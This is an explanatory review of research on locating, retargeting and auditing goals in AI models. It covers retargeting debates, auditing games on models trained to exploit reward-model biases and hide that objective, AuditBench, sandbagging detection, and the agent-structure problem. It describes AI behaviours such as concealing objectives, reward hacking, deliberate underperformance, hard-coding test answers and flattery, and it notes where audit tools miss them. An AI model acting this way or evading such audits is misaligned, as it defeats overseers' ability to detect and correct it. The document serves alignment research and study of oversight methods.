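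Wentworth roughly pictured the search as a subroutine, and Shah asked what would then set its subgoals. The developers might replace the part that sets them with a fixed concept of human values. But Shah asked why, if the system could work well with a fixed concept there, gradient descent hadn't already put in a fixed concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that the search process sets many of the subgoals itself, by calling itself. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may start by searching for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Developers should change only the outermost call. If they replaced Seattle with Denver in that call, the search would pick new stops along the way on its own.

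This partly persuaded Shah. He agreed that a trained model could plausibly have such a design, and he saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, although he was unsure where the model's concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search. Neither of them could point to a trained network that settled the matter.

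### Would a retargeted model be any good?

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, put the objection about heuristics in terms of competition. His example was Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many specialised heuristics for winning. Suppose someone retargets Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible until the end of the game. (Xu's own version was to maximise the largest number of pawns the player ever has, which is trivial because a player starts with all eight and can't gain any.) The procedure for searching through moves still works. But the heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win are no use, and someone would have to recompute the endgame tables, which store results for positions with few pieces. Xu thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

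An AI retargeted to human values could be in the same position. It might have a concept of human values but be bad at estimating an action's long-term effects on them, so it would lose out to AIs that kept their original goals and heuristics. Xu expected the gap to be large, because good heuristics tend to multiply a system's speed. He compared sorting a list by random shuffling with quicksort, a standard algorithm. For a list of 20 items, random shuffling takes about 2.4 × 10^18 attempts on average, while quicksort takes about 70 comparisons.

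Wentworth largely accepted that most tasks favour specialised heuristics. But he said that systems that specialised won't be generally intelligent, and he expected most of the risk to come from generally intelligent ones. Xu replied that general systems can still be far better at some things than at others, just as humans find it much easier to pursue status than to construct large cubes of iron.

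Another commenter conceded that retargeted AIs might be inefficient but doubted that this would matter much. The commenter argued that developers with the tools could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values well enough. Xu thought that even moderate competition would be a problem, because he was imagining an efficiency loss much worse than tenfold.

Even if Xu's objection is right, retargeting could work, but the model would then have to learn new heuristics. That would require more training, which could change the goal again. Wentworth's suggestion of retargeting repeatedly during training would help if the tools worked reliably every time.

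### Could anyone retarget a human?

Humans are the most familiar general-purpose planners, so Shah asked whether someone who could read and edit a brain could easily retarget an adult, and he expected not. Wentworth thought the answer was basically yes, although the result would be very unlike a normal person. His example was an acquaintance whose job, over a couple of years, included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party. Since people can take on such varied tasks, he argued, they must have a search process that accepts new goals. He admitted that most people seldom use it and mostly act on answers they already have, but said that someone with one goal wired in would pursue it single-mindedly.

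The question came up again after Wentworth posted the yearly update of *The Plan*, his research strategy, on 31 December 2025. The plan still ends with retargeting the search. One commenter accepted that, after perhaps a century of research in philosophy and neuroscience, someone might be able to edit a person to work on a particular maths problem for ten minutes, since people already spend short periods on problems that have little to do with the rest of their lives. But the commenter denied that this shows that a mind has a slot for its ultimate goal, because over longer periods the person's habits, principles and interests, which are spread throughout the mind, would take over again.

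A second commenter was more hopeful, because people can plan for completely different, hypothetical goals almost as well as for their own. An edit might only have to start this kind of thinking and keep it from ending.

The first commenter responded with a thought experiment in which a clever person spends 50 years alone on an island with everything she needs. The commenter asked whether a small edit at the start could get her to spend a significant part of that time on one open problem in algebraic number theory. Sooner or later she would wonder why she was working on it. The editor couldn't remove her ability to wonder, because a mathematician constantly has to ask which questions are worth her time. The editor could give her false memories of a reward for solving the problem, but anyone able to make the reward convincing could probably offer a real one. Making her fascinated by the problem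 might work if she already found it interesting. After a few hours of looking for a good edit, the commenter was somewhat more optimistic, at least for well-defined research problems and if the editor would accept about a tenth of her full effort.

The example is a problem for Wentworth's reply to Shah, because developers can change the outermost call only if there is one. A person asked why she is going to the shop will give a reason, and perhaps a reason for that reason, but the chain may branch into several aims or stop at a habit. An AI might be organised more neatly, but the first commenter thought it very likely that a generally intelligent AI's values would be as scattered as a person's.

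### Does the model have the right concept?

Wentworth has worked more on the first assumption, about concepts, than on the second. His standard example of a natural abstraction is a gas in a box. Its molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. After a short while, an observer can predict only what follows from the gas's total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This limit is a fact about the gas, so humans, aliens and superintelligences all have reason to use the same three concepts.

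Wentworth has tried to extend this idea with *natural latents*. A natural latent is, roughly, information that an observer could recover from any of several parts of a system and that accounts for everything she could learn about one part from the others. The energy of the gas is an example. An observer can estimate it from either half of the box, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about one half from the other. "What the user intends" is much harder to treat this way. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth says that how networks represent the structure of their environment is a wide-open question, and that he doesn't yet know what the next advance will look like.

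The 2023 version of *The Plan* explains why Wentworth doesn't think existing tools are good enough to retarget a model. He considers ROME, which edits a fact in a language model by slightly changing its weights, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wentworth says such edits aren't reliable because the components they change turn out to represent several things at once. He blames researchers for assuming that neurons, directions, or parts of weight matrices are the units in which a network represents concepts, instead of finding out what the units are. Retargeting also requires an accurate account of the human concept, since otherwise nobody can check that the translation is right.

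The concept does not have to match perfectly. Let U be the score that a plan deserves according to what the developers want, and V the score it gets according to the model's concept, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If u is the best plan by the first standard and v the best by the second, then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

so a model that optimises for V loses at most 2ε. Wentworth uses this result to argue that a concept can be approximate as long as it is approximately right everywhere. A concept that is nearly right for ordinary plans and badly wrong for a few strange ones is dangerous, because a powerful search may well find the strange ones. He gives the example of a Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made, and which therefore produced huge numbers of useless thumbtacks.

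Models may well learn concepts of the dangerous sort, because training makes a concept only as precise as the training objective requires. An assistant's concept of what users want may be accurate for everyday requests but indefinite for situations no user has been in. Critics of retargeting have compared this to someone in the eighteenth century deciding whether to eat meat by asking whether animals have souls. A sympathetic listener today might take the question to be about consciousness, the capacity to suffer or moral status, which don't always give the same answer. As a retargeted model learns more about the world, its target could likewise develop into any of several more precise concepts, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it becomes the right one.

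Developers could try to deal with this by making the target part of training, for example by rewarding the model according to what its search aims at. Training would then favor refining the concept as the model became more capable. But the developers would need a good specification of the target, and training on a poor one is risky.

Another commenter on the 2025 update argued that human values may be an exception to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so they may not be natural for an AI with a different kind of mind. How people's values would develop with more learning and reflection also depends on the human mind, and the commenter doubted that an AI would form a concept of this without being taught it. Wentworth himself had guessed in 2022 that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's terms than "human values".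 The assumption about concepts is therefore more plausible for modest targets, such as doing what a particular user asks, but these leave more for the user to get right.

### What imperfect tools are worth

Shah also preferred the elaborate schemes because they still benefit from interpretability tools that work only partly. One such scheme is *debate*, in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Even if the tools reveal only whether particular neurons are active, one debater could warn the judge that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens and is probably planning to turn on people. Retargeting can't use such evidence, because developers can't find the goal or write a new one just from knowing that a few neurons respond to pathogens. Shah acknowledged that, on some assumptions, such partial evidence might not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all.

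Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points on which the choice between the approaches depends. In the original post he had said that if either of his assumptions fails, many of the other schemes would probably have problems too. He added that a model without retargetable search might also be less dangerous. His point about the other schemes is convincing for the assumption about concepts, since interpretability is of little use if nobody can recognise what a model represents. It is less convincing for the assumption about search, because the debater's warning depends on one recognisable concept and would be just as useful against an opponent that worked entirely by heuristics.

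Another suggestion in the same discussion was that if developers could detect a search process and read its target but not change it, they could retrain the model with different settings until they got one with the target they wanted. Each new model would learn heuristics for its own goal from the start, which avoids Xu's objection. Retraining a large model is expensive, but developers might not have to finish every run, since the search process could appear and settle on a target well before the end.

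## Reading and auditing a model's goal

Reading a model's goal means decoding it from the model's activations and using it to decide whether to deploy the model. Developers could then refuse to deploy a model even if they couldn't change its goal. Auditing is less demanding because auditors ask whether a model has an objective that its developers didn't intend, and they can use any evidence, including the model's answers and its training data.

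### What the two strategies need

Reading requires a goal to pass only two of the five tests: the goal must be readable, and the model must use it. But the decoder must also recognise goals that the developers didn't expect, which a probe trained on a fixed list of goals can't do. The model must also keep using the same goal after deployment, when its inputs will differ from those researchers used to test the decoder.

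An audit can succeed even if nothing in the model passes any of the tests. Suppose a model praises bad business plans, and auditors find that its training rewarded praise. The developers will want to fix this whether praise is the model's goal or only a habit. Interpretability tools can help auditors decide where to look. If they find a feature related to flattery, they might show the model some bad poems and base their conclusion on its replies.

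Both strategies have more trouble showing that a model has no unintended objective than finding one. Developers know what to worry about once auditors find such an objective, but if the auditors find nothing, the model may be fine or they may have looked in the wrong place.

### How a readable goal could mislead

A decoder applied to an assistant model might return "keep Anna from finding out" because the user asked for help with a surprise party, in which case the goal will be gone by the next conversation. Every request gives a language model a temporary goal, so an accurate report of the current goal may reveal nothing about what the model would do under other instructions. Researchers could vary the requests and see which goals persist, but they could easily miss a goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as when the model controls a bank account.

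A goal represented inside a model may also be someone else's. A model summarising a crime novel has to keep track of what the thief wants, and a model haggling over a price will do better if it represents what the seller wants. Researchers could check whose goal it is by intervening to change "steal the painting" to "steal the necklace". If only the model's predictions about the thief change, the goal was the thief's. This is harder to tell when the model is playing the thief, because its prediction of what the thief does next is then also its own next action.

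A decoded goal may be only one of several the model has. An assistant could aim both to help users and to get high ratings from them, and for most requests the two goals would lead to the same answer. An auditor who decoded only "help the user" would approve the model. Even decoding both goals wouldn't be enough to predict what the model does when they conflict.

### A model trained to please reward models

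*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The researchers based the objective on a known weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Reward models make systematic errors, or biases, so a chat model can earn high scores for things nobody wants. Marks and colleagues set out to produce a model that would do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

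Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it, with some changes, on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have given an unwanted behaviour in order to study it.) Marks and colleagues first trained the original model on synthetic documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring responses that recommend films, give a country's population in brackets, or use needless decimal places, as in "July has 31.0 days". They then fine-tuned the model on responses that exploit the biases and used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behaviour. They also trained the model to hide its objective. This is consistent with one of the 52 supposed biases, that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in the training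 process may have affected the model's behaviour.

The researchers left some biases out of the later training, so the model had trained on documents that described them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It exploited them anyway, which is hard to explain if it had learned only a separate habit for each rewarded bias. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. A slightly different explanation is that it imitates the kind of AI system that the documents describe.

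The replication held out five biases and got the same result with only one training method. The model also came to exploit the held-out biases when it trained on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses, but not when it trained on the high-scoring responses alone. Two models that have read the same documents may therefore both exploit the trained biases even though one has learned something general and the other something closer to a list of habits.

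### The auditing game

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Because this team had neither the weights nor the data, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference. It also includes only one team without access.

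The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) singles out the inspection of active features as the way teams identified the objective. The autoencoder was unusually well suited to this audit because it had itself been trained on the synthetic documents, so its dictionary could include features for the biases the auditors needed to find.

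Unusual prompts also revealed part of the model's hidden objective. Information about reward model biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when auditors had the original model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits. An auditor without access to the weights could have found such samples by drawing enough of them. In the replication, both techniques worked on the model before it was trained to hide its objective, but almost never afterwards.

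### What the auditors located

To win the game, a team had to identify the model's objective but did not have to find where the model stored it. The auditors inferred the objective from features that were active when the model replied, documents that described the biases, and responses that exploited them. Marks and colleagues could confirm that the auditors were right because they had trained the model themselves, but with an ordinary model nobody would have a known answer to check against.

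The replication came closer to finding a single representation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues looked at the 20 features that were most active at the marker that opens the model's turn. One of them was also active on the synthetic documents and at the words where the model quoted a population, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these different behaviours.

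In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who knew only this would probably not connect the feature with reward models, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team. The feature may represent the aim of getting a high score, or it may only mark the odd habits from the documents. To show that the model uses it as a goal, researchers would have to change the feature and see the model stop exploiting any of the biases or, better still, start exploiting different ones. The evidence supports the view that the model has a general objective, but nobody has shown that this objective is located in a specific part of the model.

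### Automated auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays the same game with chat, interpretability and data-search tools. In one run, the agent suspected from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. Single agents found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs, partly because they often stuck to their first ideas. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so success rates may be lower on other models.

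Even 42% would make a clean audit only mildly reassuring. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden objective before the audit, and d the probability that the audit finds it if it's there. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 10% and d = 42%, this is about 6%. An audit that found 95% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 0.6%.

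A single model is also a poor basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained, in one of two ways, not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

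| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

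The three best tools work from outside the model. Tools that use its internal activity helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, raising the agent's average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, agents that had internal tools did slightly worse than agents that could only chat. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating these false confessions.

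Internal tools still sometimes helped a lot. Some of the models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when users asked about specific legislation. For one of them, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. With each of two outside tools, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Agents also sometimes failed to act on a useful feature. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder turned up a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

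Some failures on *AuditBench* may occur because the models rarely show the behaviour the auditor is looking for, rather than because of the tools. *AuditBench* also includes versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 of these. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model.

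### Models that describe activations or themselves

Auditors have to work out what a feature means before they can use it. Another approach is to train a language model to explain activations in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from the model under investigation into a second copy of it, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?" They train the copy on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the first model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after those that produced the activations.

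They tried this on models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every earlier internal tool, and on three of them it also matched or beat the best method of any kind. But it is often wrong, and it tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt.

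*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and get the right answer from that, as someone reading the conversation could. Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this by using models that had learned facts about invented people. They gave the model only a person's name and asked the oracle about, for example, the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without the special training. So the oracles recover some information that isn't in the text, but not much.

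Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method needs no examples of correct answers. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. But a description can do this without being true, since the second copy needs only wording that it can turn back into the right numbers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the descriptions on tasks such as detecting when a model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training, but longer training could make it worse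 on some of them.

Researchers can also train a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of one model to have different known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached this adapter to the AuditBench models, the investigating agent succeeded in 59% of runs. The next best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the advantage may be very small.

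The result most relevant to finding goals comes from the replicated model that exploits reward models. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. But in answers to 100 questions, it never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have learned a good deal about its habits but not the goal that connected them. This may be partly because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model.

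### When questioning a model is enough

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suspected that tools that read a model's internals often get credit for information an auditor could get just by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts about a case. In one scenario, the decision is whether an AI breaks its safety rules, and the hidden rule might depend on how closely people are watching, whether the system keeps logs, and how risky the request is. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and others had no training in explaining themselves. An outside AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

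When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the less successful tools mostly detect what the facts are rather than which ones determine the answer. In terms of the five tests, these tools find readable information that the model may not use. The rules were simple and the models had only about two billion parameters, so Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder.

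Sometimes neither approach works. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) challenged auditors to find models that deliberately do badly on tests. Shenoy and colleagues say that none of the ten detection methods in that game, which included questioning, probes and further training, reliably found them. Further training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't underperforming, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been doing badly on purpose. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of the underperforming models' responses described something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the responses from similar models that weren't underperforming.

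### Do planted objectives resemble unplanned ones?

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues argue that their model is a realistic test because reward models do have biases and ordinary chat models do learn to exploit them. They also think its behaviour on the held-out biases makes it comparable to an AI with a misaligned goal. The developers of Anthropic's auditing agents warn, however, that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues say their planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of what a model represents.

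The model built by Marks and colleagues was also unusual in that its training data contained documents explaining the errors it would exploit. An auditor could search for these documents, and the autoencoder could learn relevant features from them. If a model instead came to value high scores simply because they kept following certain responses, its training data might contain no description of that goal.

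Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, but an activation oracle's success still varied widely. On average, it led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been part of the developers' original preference training, which is closer to how an unplanned behaviour would arise. The rate was also low (16.3%) for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's responses.

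These models had only about a billion parameters, and a taste for Italian food is very different from a hidden objective. Still, the results suggest that success rates for unplanned goals would be lower than the published ones. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results by comparing each model's activations with those of the same model before it acquired the quirk. Auditors of a real model often have no such earlier version, and if the unintended goal developed gradually during training, a version that differed only in lacking the goal may never have existed.

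A model may also represent unplanned behaviours differently from planned ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that underperforms might not represent itself as doing so deliberately. A decoder used to look for an intention to fail would then find nothing, even though the model's scores were too low.

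## Why these strategies assume that agent-like behaviour has agent-like structure behind it

People who want to read or replace a model's goal usually infer from its behaviour that there is a goal to find. The model gets things done in varied circumstances, so it seems to contain something that it is trying to achieve and a process that works out how. Getting from there to a goal that researchers can use takes six premises:

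1. The model reliably achieves goals.
2. A goal and a search process produced that behaviour.
3. The goal and the search process are in the network itself, not in its training history, the software around it or the reasoning it writes out.
4. They are separable from the rest of the network.
5. Researchers' tools can find them.
6. What the tools find will govern the model's behaviour in new situations.

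Wentworth states only two assumptions for retargeting, about the model's concepts and its search process, but the proposal depends on all six premises. A model could satisfy any one of them without satisfying the next.

### From success to a goal and a search process

Researchers can test whether a model reliably achieves goals without looking inside it, but the result means little unless the tests are varied. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops. A program that only follows the left-hand wall will solve every such maze without a map or a plan. Testing it on mazes with loops could reveal this, because it might go round in circles forever.

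A system can also have a goal without searching. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial and turns the heating on or off. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski calls this kind of optimization "control" and distinguishes it from "selection", which evaluates candidates and returns the best one. He points out that Hubinger and colleagues restricted their discussion of mesa-optimizers to selection. Anyone can read or turn the thermostat's dial, so it passes all five tests for a goal. Even a goal that people can set is therefore not evidence of a search process.

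Hubinger and colleagues expected search both because tasks are varied and because searching with a simple goal may be a more compact way to produce complicated behaviour than storing a list of responses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that search uses some of a network's fixed amount of computation, which could go into better heuristics instead, and that gradient descent doesn't favour short programs enough to make up for this. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes.

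There is firmer support for the idea that capable agents need a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that does well enough at a varied set of goals with several steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They extract this knowledge by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that a robot's grip holds on 70% of attempts. Before making ten attempts, the robot has to commit itself to one of two outcomes, "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". A good agent will choose "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards, and the point at which it switches reveals that it puts the chance somewhere near 70%. Longer goals give better estimates. If P is the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to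 a perfect agent, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and P = 70%, this is about 22 percentage points when n is 10 and about 2 when n is 1,000. Agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action are an exception, since they can perform perfectly without learning any of these probabilities.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Later papers that relax both assumptions include *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). Nayebi also drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal, and assumes only that it does well on average.

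These theorems support less of the second premise than they seem to. The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices, so it would extract the same world model from a table of all those choices. They say that their result does not show that the agent uses its world model for planning. Their agents also receive each goal from outside, so the proof has no bearing on whether an agent represents a goal of its own.

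Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considers the conjecture that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The researcher Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof. Wentworth wants a theorem about the system's internal structure, so showing that the system behaves as if it had these parts would not count. He sets a higher bar for a disproof than for a proof, because a disproof has to rule out every realistic way of making the conjecture precise, while a proof needs only one.

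### Planners outside the network

A giant lookup table lists an action for every sequence of observations a system could receive. Like the car's table of turns, it could match an agent's behaviour without containing a goal or a search process. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not think the table settled the question, because the only way to produce such a table may be to use an agent to search for it.

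Garrabrant therefore suggested a broadened claim that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible lookup table. One of those tables behaves like an agent, but someone has to search for it.

The longer claim is more plausible than the short one but much less useful to anyone inspecting a network. Proving it would show that a competent network had a planner somewhere in its past or present, but not that researchers could find one in the weights. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaZero's network to imitate the choices of a tree search, so a planner is part of its history, whether or not the network does anything similar when run alone.

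Nobody will find a complete lookup table in a trained network, because it would be too big. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 80 steps needs about 10^80 rows, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes to exclude tables by limiting the length of the program, or by testing it in a wider range of environments, for which a table would have no rows. But this still leaves everything between a table and a planner, including large collections of heuristics. The post's goal is a theorem that gives the least agent-like structure a program can have, given its size, running time and performance. It does not yet state a precise conjecture, and it allows that some programs might perform perfectly in the long run with no such structure.

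In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint gives a more practical example of planning done in advance. Someone discovers a serious flaw in Linux and writes a script that makes a computer wait 24 hours and then use the flaw to take over other computers on the internet. To an observer, the computer seems to be carrying out a plan, but it has no world model or planner, because the person who wrote the script did the planning. Adam Jermyn replied that the script doesn't steer the world robustly, because it stops working once someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could then find another.

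A planner may also be running now, but outside the network. When AlphaZero plays normally, a tree search written by its programmers chooses the moves with the network's help. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (Hobbhahn and Peigné, 2023) describes a language model with a memory that plans by writing notes and using them later. As with chain of thought, no single pass through the network has to contain the whole plan.

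### Goal, world model and plan in one tangle

According to *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an effective agent probably needs goals, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to act and to plan, but these may exist in "some intertwined mess". In that case, a model could have a goal and a planner in some form, but nobody could remove or replace either one.

Flint's agent that adjusts its plan while it is still working out what the world is like shows how this could happen. Suppose a courier is choosing where to wait for a customer on a street 100 metres long. The evidence makes it 75% likely that the customer will appear at the 0-metre end and 25% likely that she will appear at the other, and the courier wants to minimise the expected squared distance to her. An agent with separate parts works out the two probabilities and passes them to a planner, which returns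 25 metres. Flint's agent starts anywhere, say at 60 metres. It repeatedly picks one of the two ends at random and moves a small fraction of the way towards it, using a fraction three times as large for the likelier end. It settles close to 25 metres without ever storing an overall picture of where the customer will be.

Another commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Q Home, asked whether such an agent still has to model the world independently of its planning. The agent does have to judge how well each possibility fits the evidence. The goal also remains a single part of the agent, because every adjustment depends on squared distance, which someone with the source code could replace. The example therefore counts mainly against a clean boundary between the world model and the planner. Flint suspected he could entangle them further, but he didn't show how.

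Flint's agent generally needs more computation than one with separate parts, and pressure for speed might cause the parts to separate. He describes a computer that sends out simple robots each day to collect a resource, then makes more robots like the ones that did best. It is hard to locate a world model or planner in this system. Engineers could speed it up by training a predictor on the robots' video recordings and searching for robot policies that the predictor expects to do well. The faster system has an obvious planner and an obvious world model, the predictor. But Flint suspects that this is only one way to organise information for action, and one that human engineers happen to have settled on.

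Hobbhahn and Peigné doubt that current networks contain a distinct module for optimization. A tree search repeats the same operation many times, so a network whose layers can't pass results back to earlier layers would need similar machinery in one layer after another. A network with n layers that did only n steps of search would probably perform worse than one that used the same space for heuristics.

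They compare such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She can't search through the possibilities in that time, so she relies on heuristics, many of which she learned by searching when she had more time. Her choice approximates what a search would have found. They also note that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, still plays very well with its tree search switched off, but they don't treat this as proof that it can play well without searching, since the network might be simulating moves internally.

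Hobbhahn and Peigné think that current models already optimize in a messy, distributed way and will gradually get better at it. Their post also makes testable predictions. One is that a network trained to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag will not learn the standard algorithms for this problem. Another is that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although the same tree search could work for both.

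A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* objected that a network can do many things at once in each layer, so it could have room for the repeated search machinery, especially if general search helped it with many tasks. Hobbhahn and Peigné also limit their argument to architectures like those of 2023. The argument would need rethinking for a network that passes results back to itself, because such a network can reuse the same weights for each step.

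Nayebi proves that agents which do well on several separate groups of tasks must have what he calls informational modularity, meaning that their memory preserves the distinctions each group of tasks requires. This doesn't imply that the network has separable parts, each holding the information for one group, because the proof would still hold if someone scrambled the whole memory with a reversible code.

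### Finding the structure and relying on it

Even a separable goal is no use to researchers if their tools miss or misidentify it. *The pointer resolution problem* lists this among the problems with retargeting. Hobbhahn and Peigné also doubt that tools developed on small models will work reliably on large ones. If every model has its own mixture of heuristics, a pattern that looks like search in a maze-solving network may have no counterpart in a language model.

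*Behavior versus structure* gives the main reason for wanting to find a goal and a planner inside a model. Finding agent-like structure shows that the system will act like an agent on inputs beyond those where it has already done so, which agent-like behaviour alone does not show.

Finding a planner and its goal inside a network isn't enough to predict the network's behaviour reliably if researchers understand only part of it. Someone who reads a whole sorting program can be confident that it will sort lists nobody has tried. But suppose a delivery robot has a planner that aims to deliver parcels undamaged and, elsewhere in the network, a learned habit of driving faster when it is behind schedule. If the robot was never late during testing, anyone who read the planner's goal would get a misleading idea of how the robot treats parcels on a busy day, because the planner, though real, doesn't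 always control what the robot does.

The goal may also be indefinite in situations that training never covered. Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its tasks never test. If a delivery robot is trained only on houses with one entrance, its training doesn't determine whether "the customer's door" means the front door or the nearest one. Researchers could decode its goal correctly and still not know where it would leave a parcel at a house with two entrances.

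### What each strategy needs

| Premise | Retargeting | Reading | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reliably achieves goals | Strongly | Weakly: even a clumsy model may have a goal | No |
| A goal and a search process produced the behaviour | Strongly | For the goal, but not the search | No: a bad habit counts too |
| They are in the network | Strongly | Strongly, for the goal | No: training data and transcripts are evidence |
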